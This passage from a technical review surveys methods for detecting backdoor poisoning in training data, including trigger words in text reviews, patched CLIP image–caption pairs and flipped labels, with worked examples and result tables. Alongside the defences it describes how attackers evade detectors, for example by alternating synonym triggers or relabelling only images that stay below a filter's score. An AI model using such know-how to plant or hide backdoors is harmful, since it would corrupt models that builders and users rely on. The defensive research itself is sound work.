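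Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a trigger at a random or fixed position inside a review is less conspicuous to a mechanical check than one at the start or end. That is plausible for a rule that looks for repeated endings, but the opposite may be true for perplexity. A complete phrase after the last sentence leaves the probabilities of all earlier tokens unchanged. In the middle of a sentence, the same phrase is harder to predict and makes the words after it harder to predict too. If so, a random position both weakens the backdoor and makes the text easier to detect. At the start of a text, the model has no context, so clean openings are also hard to predict and an odd phrase may stand out less.

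These predictions are based on how the score works, not on measurements. Raghuram and colleagues varied the trigger's position when they measured attack success but did not measure detection at each position. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary a text trigger's position and report how much of the poison a perplexity filter catches.

Raghuram and colleagues did test an outlier score that ignores position altogether. For each word, it compares the word's frequency in the suspected target class with its frequency in the other class:

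score(word) = log(frequency in target class / frequency in other class)

Moving a word within a text does not change either frequency. In a test with the single trigger word "Seriously" in 5% of the positive reviews, that word had the highest score, 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34. The margin is small, so the defender also inserts each high-scoring word into negative reviews and checks whether the fine-tuned model changes its answer. "Seriously" changed the answer 91% of the time, far more often than the other candidates.

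This method identifies the trigger word, so the defender can search for every text that contains it. An attacker who alternates between synonyms spreads the count over several words. Raghuram and colleagues found that the defender then has to lower the threshold and test more candidate words on the model.

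## Nearest-neighbour scores on image captions and flipped labels

Images from the web usually come with captions instead of class labels. The spectral score and activation clustering work within one class at a time, so a defender cannot apply them directly to such data. A local outlier score needs no classes, because it compares each sample only with its nearest neighbours.

### Density ratios

The simplest local score is k-dist(q), the distance from a sample q to its k-th nearest neighbour. It is large when q has few other samples nearby. Some genuine samples also lie in thinly populated regions, however, so the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

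SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q. A score near 1 means the data around q are about as dense as the data around its neighbours. A higher score means the data around q are sparser.

Suppose eleven samples have the feature values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and only the 10 is poisoned. With k = 2, its neighbours are 4 and 3, so its k-dist is 7. The 4 has a k-dist of 2 and the 3 has a k-dist of 1, so the 10 has a SLOF of (7/2 + 7/1)/2, or 5.25. No other value scores above 2. Using k-dist alone would miss the 10, because every value from 100 upwards has a k-dist of at least 10. A MAD rule would do even worse, because the 10 is the median and so has an anomaly index of 0.

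Suppose the attacker adds two more poisoned samples, at 10.5 and 11. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of each poisoned sample are the other two, and the three score 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The values at the edges of the clean groups score higher, at 2. With k = 4, each poisoned sample also has 4 and 3 as neighbours. The three then score between 1.5 and 1.7, and no clean value scores above 1.42. A local score can therefore miss a group of similar poisoned samples unless k is larger than the group.

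### A patch on 230 web pictures

CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training moves the two lists closer together for matching pairs and farther apart for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a user checks which of several captions, such as "a photo of a banana", has the list closest to the photograph's.

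Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image–caption pairs from the web. In their basic attack, they poisoned a pair by adding a 16×16 black-and-white patch to the picture and using a caption that named a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the dataset, about 230 pairs, was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison this share of a web-scale dataset for about $10 by buying expiring web domains.

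In the poisoned model's feature space, the pictures with the patch lie close together and far from everything else. Huang and colleagues compare each picture with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, which contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned picture usually has only clean neighbours, all of them far away. If the detector searched the whole dataset with k = 16, the nearest neighbours of each poisoned picture would probably be other poisoned pictures. Sampling helps Isolation Forest detect groups of outliers in the same way, by leaving few members of the group in each sample.

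The next table shows how well SLOF detected different triggers with two types of image network, a ResNet and a transformer. The false positive rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pictures. For the patch trigger, the poisoning rate was 0.01% with the ResNet and 0.1% with the transformer.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate, whole dataset | Attack success, ResNet | AUROC, ResNet | False positive rate, ResNet | AUROC, transformer | False positive rate, transformer |
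|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% or 0.1% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.25% | 0.964 | 22.9% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95% | 0.971 | 11.2% | 0.715 | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 79% | 0.996 | 0.27% | 0.977 | 12.8% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 84% | 0.999 | 0.30% | 0.966 | 22.1% |
| Blended cartoon | 0.1% | 76% | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.884 | 62.7% |
| Wave pattern | 0.1% | 67% | 0.997 | 0.04% | 0.973 | 13.0% |
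| Three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 75% | 0.987 | 4.4% | 0.862 | 56.1% |

Whether the trigger covered a small square or the whole picture made little difference with the ResNet. On raw pixels, the trigger's size strongly affected its distance from the average image. These experiments compare kinds of trigger but do not test the patch in different positions.

The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect in both networks. It puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas, and these pictures probably stay closer to other banana pictures in feature space.

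Detection was worse with the transformer for every trigger. Weaker learning of the trigger does not explain this, because the blended attack succeeded 96% of the time in the transformer and was detected with an AUROC of 0.884, while the warping attack succeeded only 12% of the time and was detected with an AUROC of 0.966. The choice of score also affected the false positive rate, which for the blended trigger in the transformer was 0.07% with plain k-dist and 62.7% with SLOF. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet and then training any other network on what remains.

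For the patch in the ResNet, a false positive rate of 0.25% means flagging about 5,750 clean pairs to catch 218 poisoned ones, so only about 4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned.

### When the patch becomes common

Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for the patch. In the next table, the second column is the average number of poisoned pairs in a batch. The last column is for local intrinsic dimensionality, a score that measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the search radius widens.

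| Poisoning rate, whole dataset | Poisoned pairs per batch | k-dist AUROC | SLOF AUROC | Local dimensionality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, a poisoned picture has about 200 other poisoned pictures in its batch. With k = 16, its neighbours can all carry the trigger, and SLOF does little better than chance. With k = 256, the neighbourhood has to include clean pictures, and detection is almost perfect again.

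This count does not explain everything, because SLOF still worked at 1% and 5%, where a batch contains more than 16 poisoned pairs on average. The poisoned pictures must have been fairly spread out at those rates, because their distance to the 16th neighbour was still larger than for clean pictures. That spread explains the k-dist results, but it does not fully explain why the density ratio also stayed high.

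Local dimensionality ranks nearly all poisoned pictures above clean ones at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and nearly all of them below at 1%. As with perplexity, the score can separate the two groups well, but a defender who deletes from the wrong end of the ranking will remove clean pictures instead of poisoned ones. With local dimensionality, the right end depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender does not know.

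In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) detect poisoned captions by their similarity to one another, which they attribute to the captions all naming the target. Their method first picks the 100 pairs whose image and caption match worst, then compares the remaining uncertain captions with those 100 and treats close matches as poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its average AUROC was 0.987 over nine attacks. At 10%, it was still between 0.968 and 0.981 for the eight attacks tested at that rate. An attacker who optimised the trigger and wrote varied captions lowered the average to 0.939.

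### Cleaning the data and other tests

Huang and colleagues tested filtering as a defence by scoring the pairs with dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), deleting the 10% with the highest scores, and training new ResNet models on the rest. DAO adjusts SLOF's ratios for the local dimension of the data, and had almost the same AUROC as SLOF in the ResNet. Attack success fell to 0% for the patch and its clean-label version, but was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most one percentage point, although these small models classified only about 17% of them correctly to begin with.

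Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four processors. Training the CLIP model that supplies the features took about 100 additional processor-hours.

The deleted tenth is about 230,000 pairs, nearly all of them clean. Deleting them may have done so little harm partly because many had no value for training. The highest-scoring pictures in the original dataset included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the lost pictures.

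The detector also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. A random batch contains fewer than one of them on average, so they look isolated in the same way as poisoned pictures. Huang and colleagues consider them an unintentional backdoor. The trigger they reconstructed for this caption worked on 92% of test photographs, while triggers reconstructed for a caption about a great white shark worked on 45% and 13%. However, the comparison favours the cake, because the search for its trigger started from a picture of the cake and the search for the shark trigger started from random values.

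Later tests of the detector gave conflicting results. Chen, Li and colleagues ran DAO against their nine attacks and found an average AUROC of 0.929 and a low of 0.827, for a clean-label attack. Filtering reduced average attack success from 80.4% to 3.7%. Some of their individual figures are inconsistent. For the blended attack, they report an AUROC of 0.845, but they also report that DAO catches all the poison at a false positive rate of 3.3%, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.967.

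*TraceGuard* reports a much worse result. The detector caught 4.8% of the patch poison while deleting 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. Over 19 attacks, it caught an average of 7.4% of the poison. The corpus for the patch test had 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million, so a CLIP model trained on it may have learned poorer features. Features from a public model that had never seen the patch would also explain the result, because such a model would not have learned to separate pictures with the patch from the others.

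### A trigger that appears in no training image

In the extreme case of trigger placement, the attacker puts the trigger in none of the training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced such an attack, called FLIP, which changes only labels. Changing 2% of CIFAR-10's labels gave 99.4% attack success and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. An attacker can do this if the labels come from crowd workers or from another model.

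The attacker chooses the labels in three steps:

1. Train "expert" models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images carry the trigger and the target label. Record how the models' weights change during training.
2. Search for labels on the clean images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way. At this stage, a label can be a mixture of classes.
3. For each image, subtract the score of the correct class from that of the best-scoring wrong class. Flip the labels of the images with the largest differences.

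A model trained on these labels should end up close to the experts, and so respond to a trigger it has never seen.

In an October 2026 paper, Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's labels, or 3%. The attacker adds the trigger, a faint wave pattern over almost the whole image, only when using the backdoor. The pattern made the model classify trucks as deer 99.7% of the time and dogs as cats 94.7% of the time.

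The trigger's position may still affect the attack's success. Dey and Islam reached a success rate of only 32.4% with a patch in one corner, whereas the original paper reported 99.9% with patches in four corners. But the position cannot affect a filter that examines only the training images, since those images are identical to the clean ones. The attacker's remaining choice is which images to relabel. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on dog images, and all but one of the new labels were "cat".

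### The same score in three feature spaces

To find images whose labels do not fit, Dey and Islam take each image's 20 nearest neighbours and score the image by the share that have a different label. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat" and 17 of its neighbours are labelled "dog", its score is 17/20, or 0.85.

They also tested the prototype score, which uses each class's average features to measure how much better an image fits another class than its assigned class. A "trimmed" version first removes the 20% of each class furthest from the average, so that flipped labels distort the averages less.

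They then changed only the features, keeping the scores and the flipped labels the same. The first set of features came from a network trained on the flipped labels. The second came from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, which they left unchanged (frozen). The third came from the first network's architecture trained on clean labels. The table gives the results for dogs labelled as cats, with the area under the precision-recall curve in the last two columns.

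| Source of the features | AUROC, neighbour score | Precision-recall area, neighbour score | Precision-recall area, trimmed prototype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Network trained on clean labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The neighbour score fails on the first network because training has already changed the features to fit the wrong labels. Training moves an image of a dog labelled "cat" towards other images labelled "cat", until its neighbours share its label. DINOv2 never receives the labels, so the image stays near other images of dogs, and its label differs from theirs.

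Training on clean labels gives the best features because it teaches the network to separate exactly these ten classes. A defender who had clean labels would not need the filter, so this setup is only a control. It shows that the architecture can produce suitable features and that the flipped labels degrade them.

A simple nearest-neighbour rule using DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the features already suit this kind of picture. But Dey and Islam warn that the method may not work on medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

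Frozen features do not improve every score. For the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering, which looks for two groups within a class, had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. Reversing the ranking would help, but the two groups on DINOv2's features held 47.7% and 52.3% of the class, too close in size to show which one contains the poison.

Dey and Islam say the result on the poisoned network is good because the network has learned the trigger, but no training image contains the trigger. It seems more likely that the mislabelled dogs formed a separate group within the class "cat". This would also explain the poor neighbour score, because each dog would have other dogs labelled "cat" as neighbours. Poisoned images with a common patch cause the same problem, because they also form a dense group.

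The CLIP results fit this account. A local score worked on the poisoned model's own features because the trigger was in the pictures, and training moved the pictures containing it away from the rest. The score was based on distances between pictures and did not use the captions. Checking labels requires features that were not shaped by those labels, whereas finding an isolated group may require the poisoned model's features, since training on the poisoned data may be what isolates the group.

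### What the thresholds cost

Dey and Islam retrained the network after filtering, three times per setting. They compared the trimmed prototype score, computed on DINOv2 features, with SPECTRE, the robust version of the spectral score, computed on the poisoned network's features.

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
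| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while filtering with the prototype score deleted about 6% of the dataset and produced a better model in both attacks. A model trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, so some of the remaining dog-to-cat errors are not caused by the backdoor.

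SPECTRE's scores are not comparable between classes, so it has to delete from every class. Its recall in the dog-to-cat attack was therefore only 0.233 with a global cut, but 0.805 with an equally large cut inside the affected class. The prototype score measures every class in the same way, so a global cut works for it.

SPECTRE therefore deletes many more clean images without being given the class that contains the poison. In the truck-to-deer attack, it had to delete 8,555 clean images to catch 90% of the flipped labels, compared with 69 for the prototype score. In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE could not reach 90% even by deleting half of every class. When Dey and Islam gave it the affected class, it caught 82.8% of the flips and deleted 1,739 clean images. The prototype score, without this information, caught 90% and deleted 2,082.

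Because SPECTRE uses a network trained on the suspect data, the whole process, including retraining, took about twice as long as training one model. The filter with frozen features added about 8% to the time of one training run.

Dey and Islam based the 6% on the neighbour score rather than the prototype score, by counting the images for which more than half of the neighbours disagreed. The same cut-off of 0.5 on the untrimmed prototype score flagged only 61 images in one attack and 3 in the other. Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups, worked much better. It flagged 1,405 and 1,630 images and caught 88% and 71% of the flipped labels, with no information about the amount of poison. Dey and Islam did not retrain a network after using that threshold.

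### A better ranking and a less safe model

The next table compares five scores on DINOv2 features for the dog-to-cat attack. Each score was used to delete 2,728 images, so only the choice of images differs. "Neighbour similarity" is a version of the neighbour score that uses degrees of similarity instead of counting labels. Confident Learning is an established method for finding label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities.

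| Score | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The two scores with the lowest AUROC gave models with less than half the attack success of the others. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but the filter deletes only the top 5.5%. The prototype scores put more of the flipped labels near the top. They must also have left some far down the list, which lowers AUROC but doesn't affect what the filter deletes.

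The precision-recall area predicts the large differences in attack success better, but it is wrong about some of the small ones. Dey and Islam take these errors as further evidence that detection scores are misleading, which is less convincing. In the runs with three repetitions, attack success with the trimmed prototype score had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between 23.0% and 25.7%, though not the much larger one between 25.7% and 56.9%.

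The filter's protection also depends on the pair of classes. For 265 of the 5,000 dogs, at least half of the nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space are cats, so an attacker could relabel these dogs as cats without pushing the neighbour score above 0.5. No truck has deer as at least half of its nearest neighbours. The trimmed prototype score removed the truck-to-deer attack almost completely but left attack success at about 24% for each of the other three pairs, which had between 72 and 265 images that could be relabelled this way. Among those three pairs, the number of such images did not predict how much of the attack would survive. The difference between having none and having some is a tentative finding too, because only one of the four pairs had none.

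Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows the prototype score and relabels only images whose score stays low. In the dog-to-cat attack, the prototype score caught 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the simpler neighbour score caught 58.5%. Choosing images this way also weakened the attack, and its success rate fell below 30% even without a filter.

Catching more of these flips hardly lowered the retrained model's attack success. When both filters deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour score caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype score caught 28.4%. Attack success after retraining was 22.2% with the neighbour score and 24.2% with the prototype score, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs.

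A filter with high recall can also fail to protect a model if the poison it misses is enough for the attack to work. In one *TraceGuard* test on an attack that poisons CLIP through its captions, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but attack success was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate control, removing every poisoned pair reduced attack success to 1.55%.

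## Scoring samples against trusted clean examples

Dey and Islam kept the poison from affecting their features by using a network that was not trained on the suspect data. SCR, published by Yang and colleagues in November 2026, uses a network trained on the poisoned data but compares each image with examples the defender has already verified as clean. It uses a MAD rule to flag suspicious classes, then a threshold calibrated on the clean examples to flag images within those classes.

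### Rebuilding an image from clean ones

By default, the defender supplies 30 verified images per class, called references. SCR then works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features of every image, references included, in a late layer.
2. For each training image, find the weighted mix of its class's references that best matches its features. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
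3. Subtract the mix from the image's features and keep the remainder, called the residual.
4. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the residuals in each class and estimate a shift that many of them share.
5. Flag the classes in which this shift is unusually strong.
6. In the flagged classes, score each residual by how far it extends in the direction of the shift, and delete the images whose score passes a threshold.

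Suppose clean images of a class range from 0 to 10 on feature A and are always 0 on feature B, and two references lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0). For a poisoned image at (7, 3), the closest mix of the references is 30% of the first and 70% of the second, which leaves a residual of (0, 3). A clean image at (1, 0) leaves no residual. Subtracting the class mean, (5, 0), would leave residuals of length 3.6 for the poisoned image and 4 for the clean one, so the clean image would look more unusual. SPECTRE deals with the same problem by rescaling the features.

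Yang and colleagues compared their mix with three simpler ways of rebuilding an image. The table shows the share of poisoned images caught, averaged over all attacks on each dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, both with 500 training images per class.

| What SCR subtracts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five nearest references | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
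| Average of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Fitted mix | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The simpler versions probably missed some attacks entirely rather than a few images in each. The 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet is four ninths, the score a filter would get if it caught every poisoned image in four of the nine attacks and flagged no class in the other five.

The direction of the shift matters because even clean images leave residuals. Thirty references can reproduce variation in at most 29 directions, but a late layer has hundreds or thousands of features. Suppose a typical residual has length 10 and the trigger adds a shift of 1 at right angles to it. The length grows only to √101, or about 10.05. But if the original residual is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, it extends only about 0.3 along any one of them, so a shift of 1 stands out when measured along its own direction. When Yang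 and colleagues scored residuals by length instead of direction, recall fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Ten MADs above the median

SCR computes the median and the MAD of the strengths of the classes' shared shifts, and flags any class more than 10 MADs above the median. Suppose nine clean classes have strengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and the poisoned class has a strength of 6.0. The median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.15, so the poisoned class is about 33 MADs above the median and the strongest clean class is 2 above it.

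A cut-off of 10 is far stricter than the 2 or 3 used in the earlier tests on traffic signs. It makes sense here because filtering a wrongly flagged class can delete many clean samples. When Yang and colleagues removed the class screen and filtered every class, the average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. With the screen, SCR flagged no class in any of the three unpoisoned datasets, so it deleted nothing.

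The screen assumes a single target class. It would also work with two in the example, because if one of the 1.1s were 6.0 instead, both targets would be about 24 MADs above the median. With five poisoned classes out of ten, however, the index of each would drop to about 1. An attack that gives every class its own target would leave no clean classes for comparison. Like the other MAD rules that compare classes, the screen also cannot work when there are only two classes in total. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

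### A threshold from thirty clean scores

Once SCR has flagged a class, it scores the references along the same direction as the training images. Let m be the mean of the n reference scores and s their standard deviation. The threshold is

m + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The number t comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is only an estimate. The square root accounts for both the variation of a new clean score around the true mean and the small error in m.

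For 30 references, which give 29 degrees of freedom, and a 1% tail, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* lists t as 2.462. Multiplying by √(31/30) gives 2.50. If the reference scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, SCR deletes images that score above 0.2 + 2.50 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of references.

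| References per class | t for a 1% tail | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.965 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.747 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.821 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.539 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.462 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.405 | 2.4 |

The threshold barely changes beyond 30 references per class. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 and found that recall levelled off at around 30, while more references still reduced false positives. Very small sets did worse because they covered too little of the variation within a class. Thirty per class is 300 images on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, that is 6% of the training set.

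The formula uses only trusted scores, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate. However, the attack must be large enough for SCR to find the shift and flag the class. Every attack in the published comparison poisoned at least 9% of its target class.

The 1% false positive rate holds only if clean training images and references have the same distribution of scores. SCR breaks this condition because it fits the direction to the training images, not the references. Some of the pattern it finds is accidental, so the training images score higher along that direction than new clean images would. This is why filtering without the class screen deletes about half of the clean data instead of 1%.

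### What SCR caught and what it deleted

Yang and colleagues ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SCR detected at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in all 30 settings. Its average false positive rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet.

These rates are shares of the clean images in all classes, although SCR deletes images only from the classes it flags. The target class is a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a hundredth of CIFAR-100. If SCR flagged only that class, it deleted about 20% of the class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and more than 40% on the other two datasets. In one Tiny ImageNet test, it must have flagged at least one other class, because it deleted about 560 clean images and the target class has only 500.

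After retraining without the flagged images, overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a model trained on the original data, and attack success averaged less than 1%. Accuracy on the target class was two to four points lower than after deleting exactly the poisoned images.

The advantage of trusted examples is clearest when most of the target class is poisoned. The poisoned share in the next table is calculated on the assumption that the attacker took the poisoned images from other classes.

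| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned share of whole dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Recall, SCR | Recall, SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% | 9% | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 1% | 50% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 1% | 67% | 100% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 5% | 83% | 99.4% | 82.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, frequency pattern | 5% | 91% | 100% | 90.7% |

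SPECTRE's last two figures are no better than chance. In nearly every setting, it deleted exactly as many images as were poisoned, so Yang and colleagues apparently gave it the exact poisoning rate. Deleting that many images at random from the target class would give a recall equal to the poisoned share of the class. In the Tiny ImageNet patch test, SPECTRE did worse than that and deleted about 495 clean images, nearly all the clean images in the class, probably because it treated the poisoned majority as normal. It did better in some other settings, such as an attack that poisoned half of a CIFAR-100 class, where it caught 93% of the poisoned images.

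SCR defines normal using the references, so it does not need most of the samples it scores to be clean. This is its main advantage over the spectral score and related methods for a defender who can get the references.

### If a reference is poisoned

It is less clear how a defender would get the trusted examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a detector that examines the frequencies in an image. With 100 trusted images, the detector caught 99.95% of the poison, but when one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught only 3.11%. Checking images by eye does not solve the problem, because human inspectors were good at noticing changed labels but did little better than chance at finding clean-label poison.

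That figure does not apply to SCR, which works differently. SCR's threshold, considered by itself, is less fragile. Suppose the clean reference scores are all 0 and every poisoned image scores D. One poisoned reference among 30 puts the threshold at 0.49D, two put it at 0.70D and three at 0.86D, all still below D. A fourth raises it to D, and any variation among the clean scores then pushes it higher.

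The rebuilding step is more vulnerable to a poisoned reference. In the two-feature example, a third reference at (7, 3) would reproduce the poisoned image exactly, leaving no residual to score. In practice, the harm from one such reference would depend on how closely the other poisoned images resemble it.

Zeng and colleagues' solution is to search the suspect data for a clean subset. Their method looks for a split in which a model trained on one part predicts the other part badly, because they expect poisoning to change the data's distribution. They report that, across a wide range of attacks, every image the method selected was clean. A defender could use such a subset as reference examples.

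An inspection thorough enough to find clean examples may also turn up poisoned ones, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use both. Their default on CIFAR-10 is two clean images per class and two poisoned images, or 22 in total. A network trained on CIFAR-100 measures how similar each training image is to these 22. The estimated probability of poison is

sum of the weights of the poisoned examples / sum of all weights

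where each weight grows exponentially with similarity. SAGE deletes images with a probability of at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, the poisoned ones therefore need ten times as much weight on average.

This lowered the success rates of four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 10% of the target class from 90–94% to 13–46%. The remaining rates are much higher than those after SCR, but the attacks were different and SAGE needed far fewer verified images.

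The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. In tests on poison without a trigger, SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified examples covered every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. A clean image from a class with no verified examples has nothing similar to match, so a poisoned example can easily get too much weight. SCR avoids this by using separate verified examples for each class.

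### Telltale and the shape of the loss curve

Telltale, described by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, needs no verified examples. It records each sample's loss after every epoch of training to produce a loss curve. A single loss value is an unreliable sign of poisoning. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean samples end training with losses as low as those of poisoned samples, so no fixed threshold separates the two precisely. Gao and colleagues also found that poisoned images had lower losses than clean ones in an ordinary patch attack, but higher losses in Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

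Telltale therefore compares whole curves:

1. Keep only the part of each curve after the training has settled, typically the last 25 to 35 of 120 epochs.
2. Compress it with a small network to remove noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the result as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its starting point).
4. Group the samples with DBSCAN and delete those that fall outside the main group.

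DBSCAN does not require a fixed number of groups, which helps when the data are clean. K-means, fixed at two groups, flagged 51% of a clean CIFAR-10 training set, while Telltale flagged 1.24%.

The Fourier transform helps because separating amplitude from phase changes which curves lie close together. It adds no information, since the compressed curve can be recovered from it. Without the transform, recall on a patch attack was 83.3% and the false positive rate was 40.1%, compared with 99.9% and 0.17% for the full method. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because DBSCAN links samples within a fixed radius and the transform changes the distances between them. A radius that suits the transformed curves may not suit the untransformed ones, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted it.

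They summarise their results as a recall of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61%, but some of their tests fall outside these limits. Recall was 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits, and the false positive rate was 0.75% on ImageNet and 1.24% on the clean dataset.

Telltale also covers cases that SCR does not. It does not need the data to be divided into classes. When Gao and colleagues put a white square on 1% of the photographs used to train an age estimator, Telltale detected all the poisoned photographs. In a Narcissus attack that poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images, 0.5% of the target class, it detected 24 of them (96%). However, its false positive rate was 0.61%, so it also removed about 300 clean images.

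### Patches, whole-image triggers and blended features

Both methods were tested against patches, faint whole-image patterns, slight warping and triggers that differ from image to image. The next table compares their results on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates given as a share of the whole dataset.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate, SCR | Recall, SCR | False positive rate, SCR | Poisoning rate, Telltale | Recall, Telltale | False positive rate, Telltale |
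|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 98.2% | 1.02% | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended pattern | 1% | 100% | 1.12% | 1% | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| Warping | 5% | 99.9% | 1.37% | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Different for each image | 5% | 100% | 1.37% | 1% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 98.6% | 3.57% | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |

The patch was the hardest trigger for SCR and the easiest for Telltale, but the differences are small. For SCR, the difference is nine missed patches out of 500. Telltale missed 67 warped images and 14 with individual triggers. The backdoored model assigned about 60% of these to classes other than the target, so many of them may have contributed little to the attack. The two methods were tested in separate experiments, and Telltale was not among Yang and colleagues' eight baselines, so the table can't show which is better.

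The last row is an attack designed to make the features of poisoned images blend into those of clean ones, and most detectors did worse against it. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that SPECTRE caught 83.4% of the poison, while three other baselines caught between 1% and 64%. Another baseline, AGPD, caught 97% with a false positive rate of 0.17%, arguably better than SCR's result. On Tiny ImageNet, AGPD caught about as much but flagged a third of the clean images, while SCR flagged 0.3%.

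Confusion Training trains a model on the suspect data together with deliberately mislabelled clean images. Its results depended heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues found that it caught none of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10, while Gao and colleagues, who used a lower poisoning rate, found that it caught 93.5%. A single result against this attack is therefore weak evidence for or against a detector.

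Neither comparison tests the effect of the trigger's position. Yang and colleagues describe their patch as fixed, and Gao and colleagues always put their white square in the bottom-right corner. Moving the patch from image to image might weaken the shared shift that SCR detects, unless the network learns to respond to the patch the same way wherever it appears. Adap-Blend is the closest test of this, because its poisoned images carry different parts of the pattern. SCR still caught at least 98.6% of those images on every dataset.

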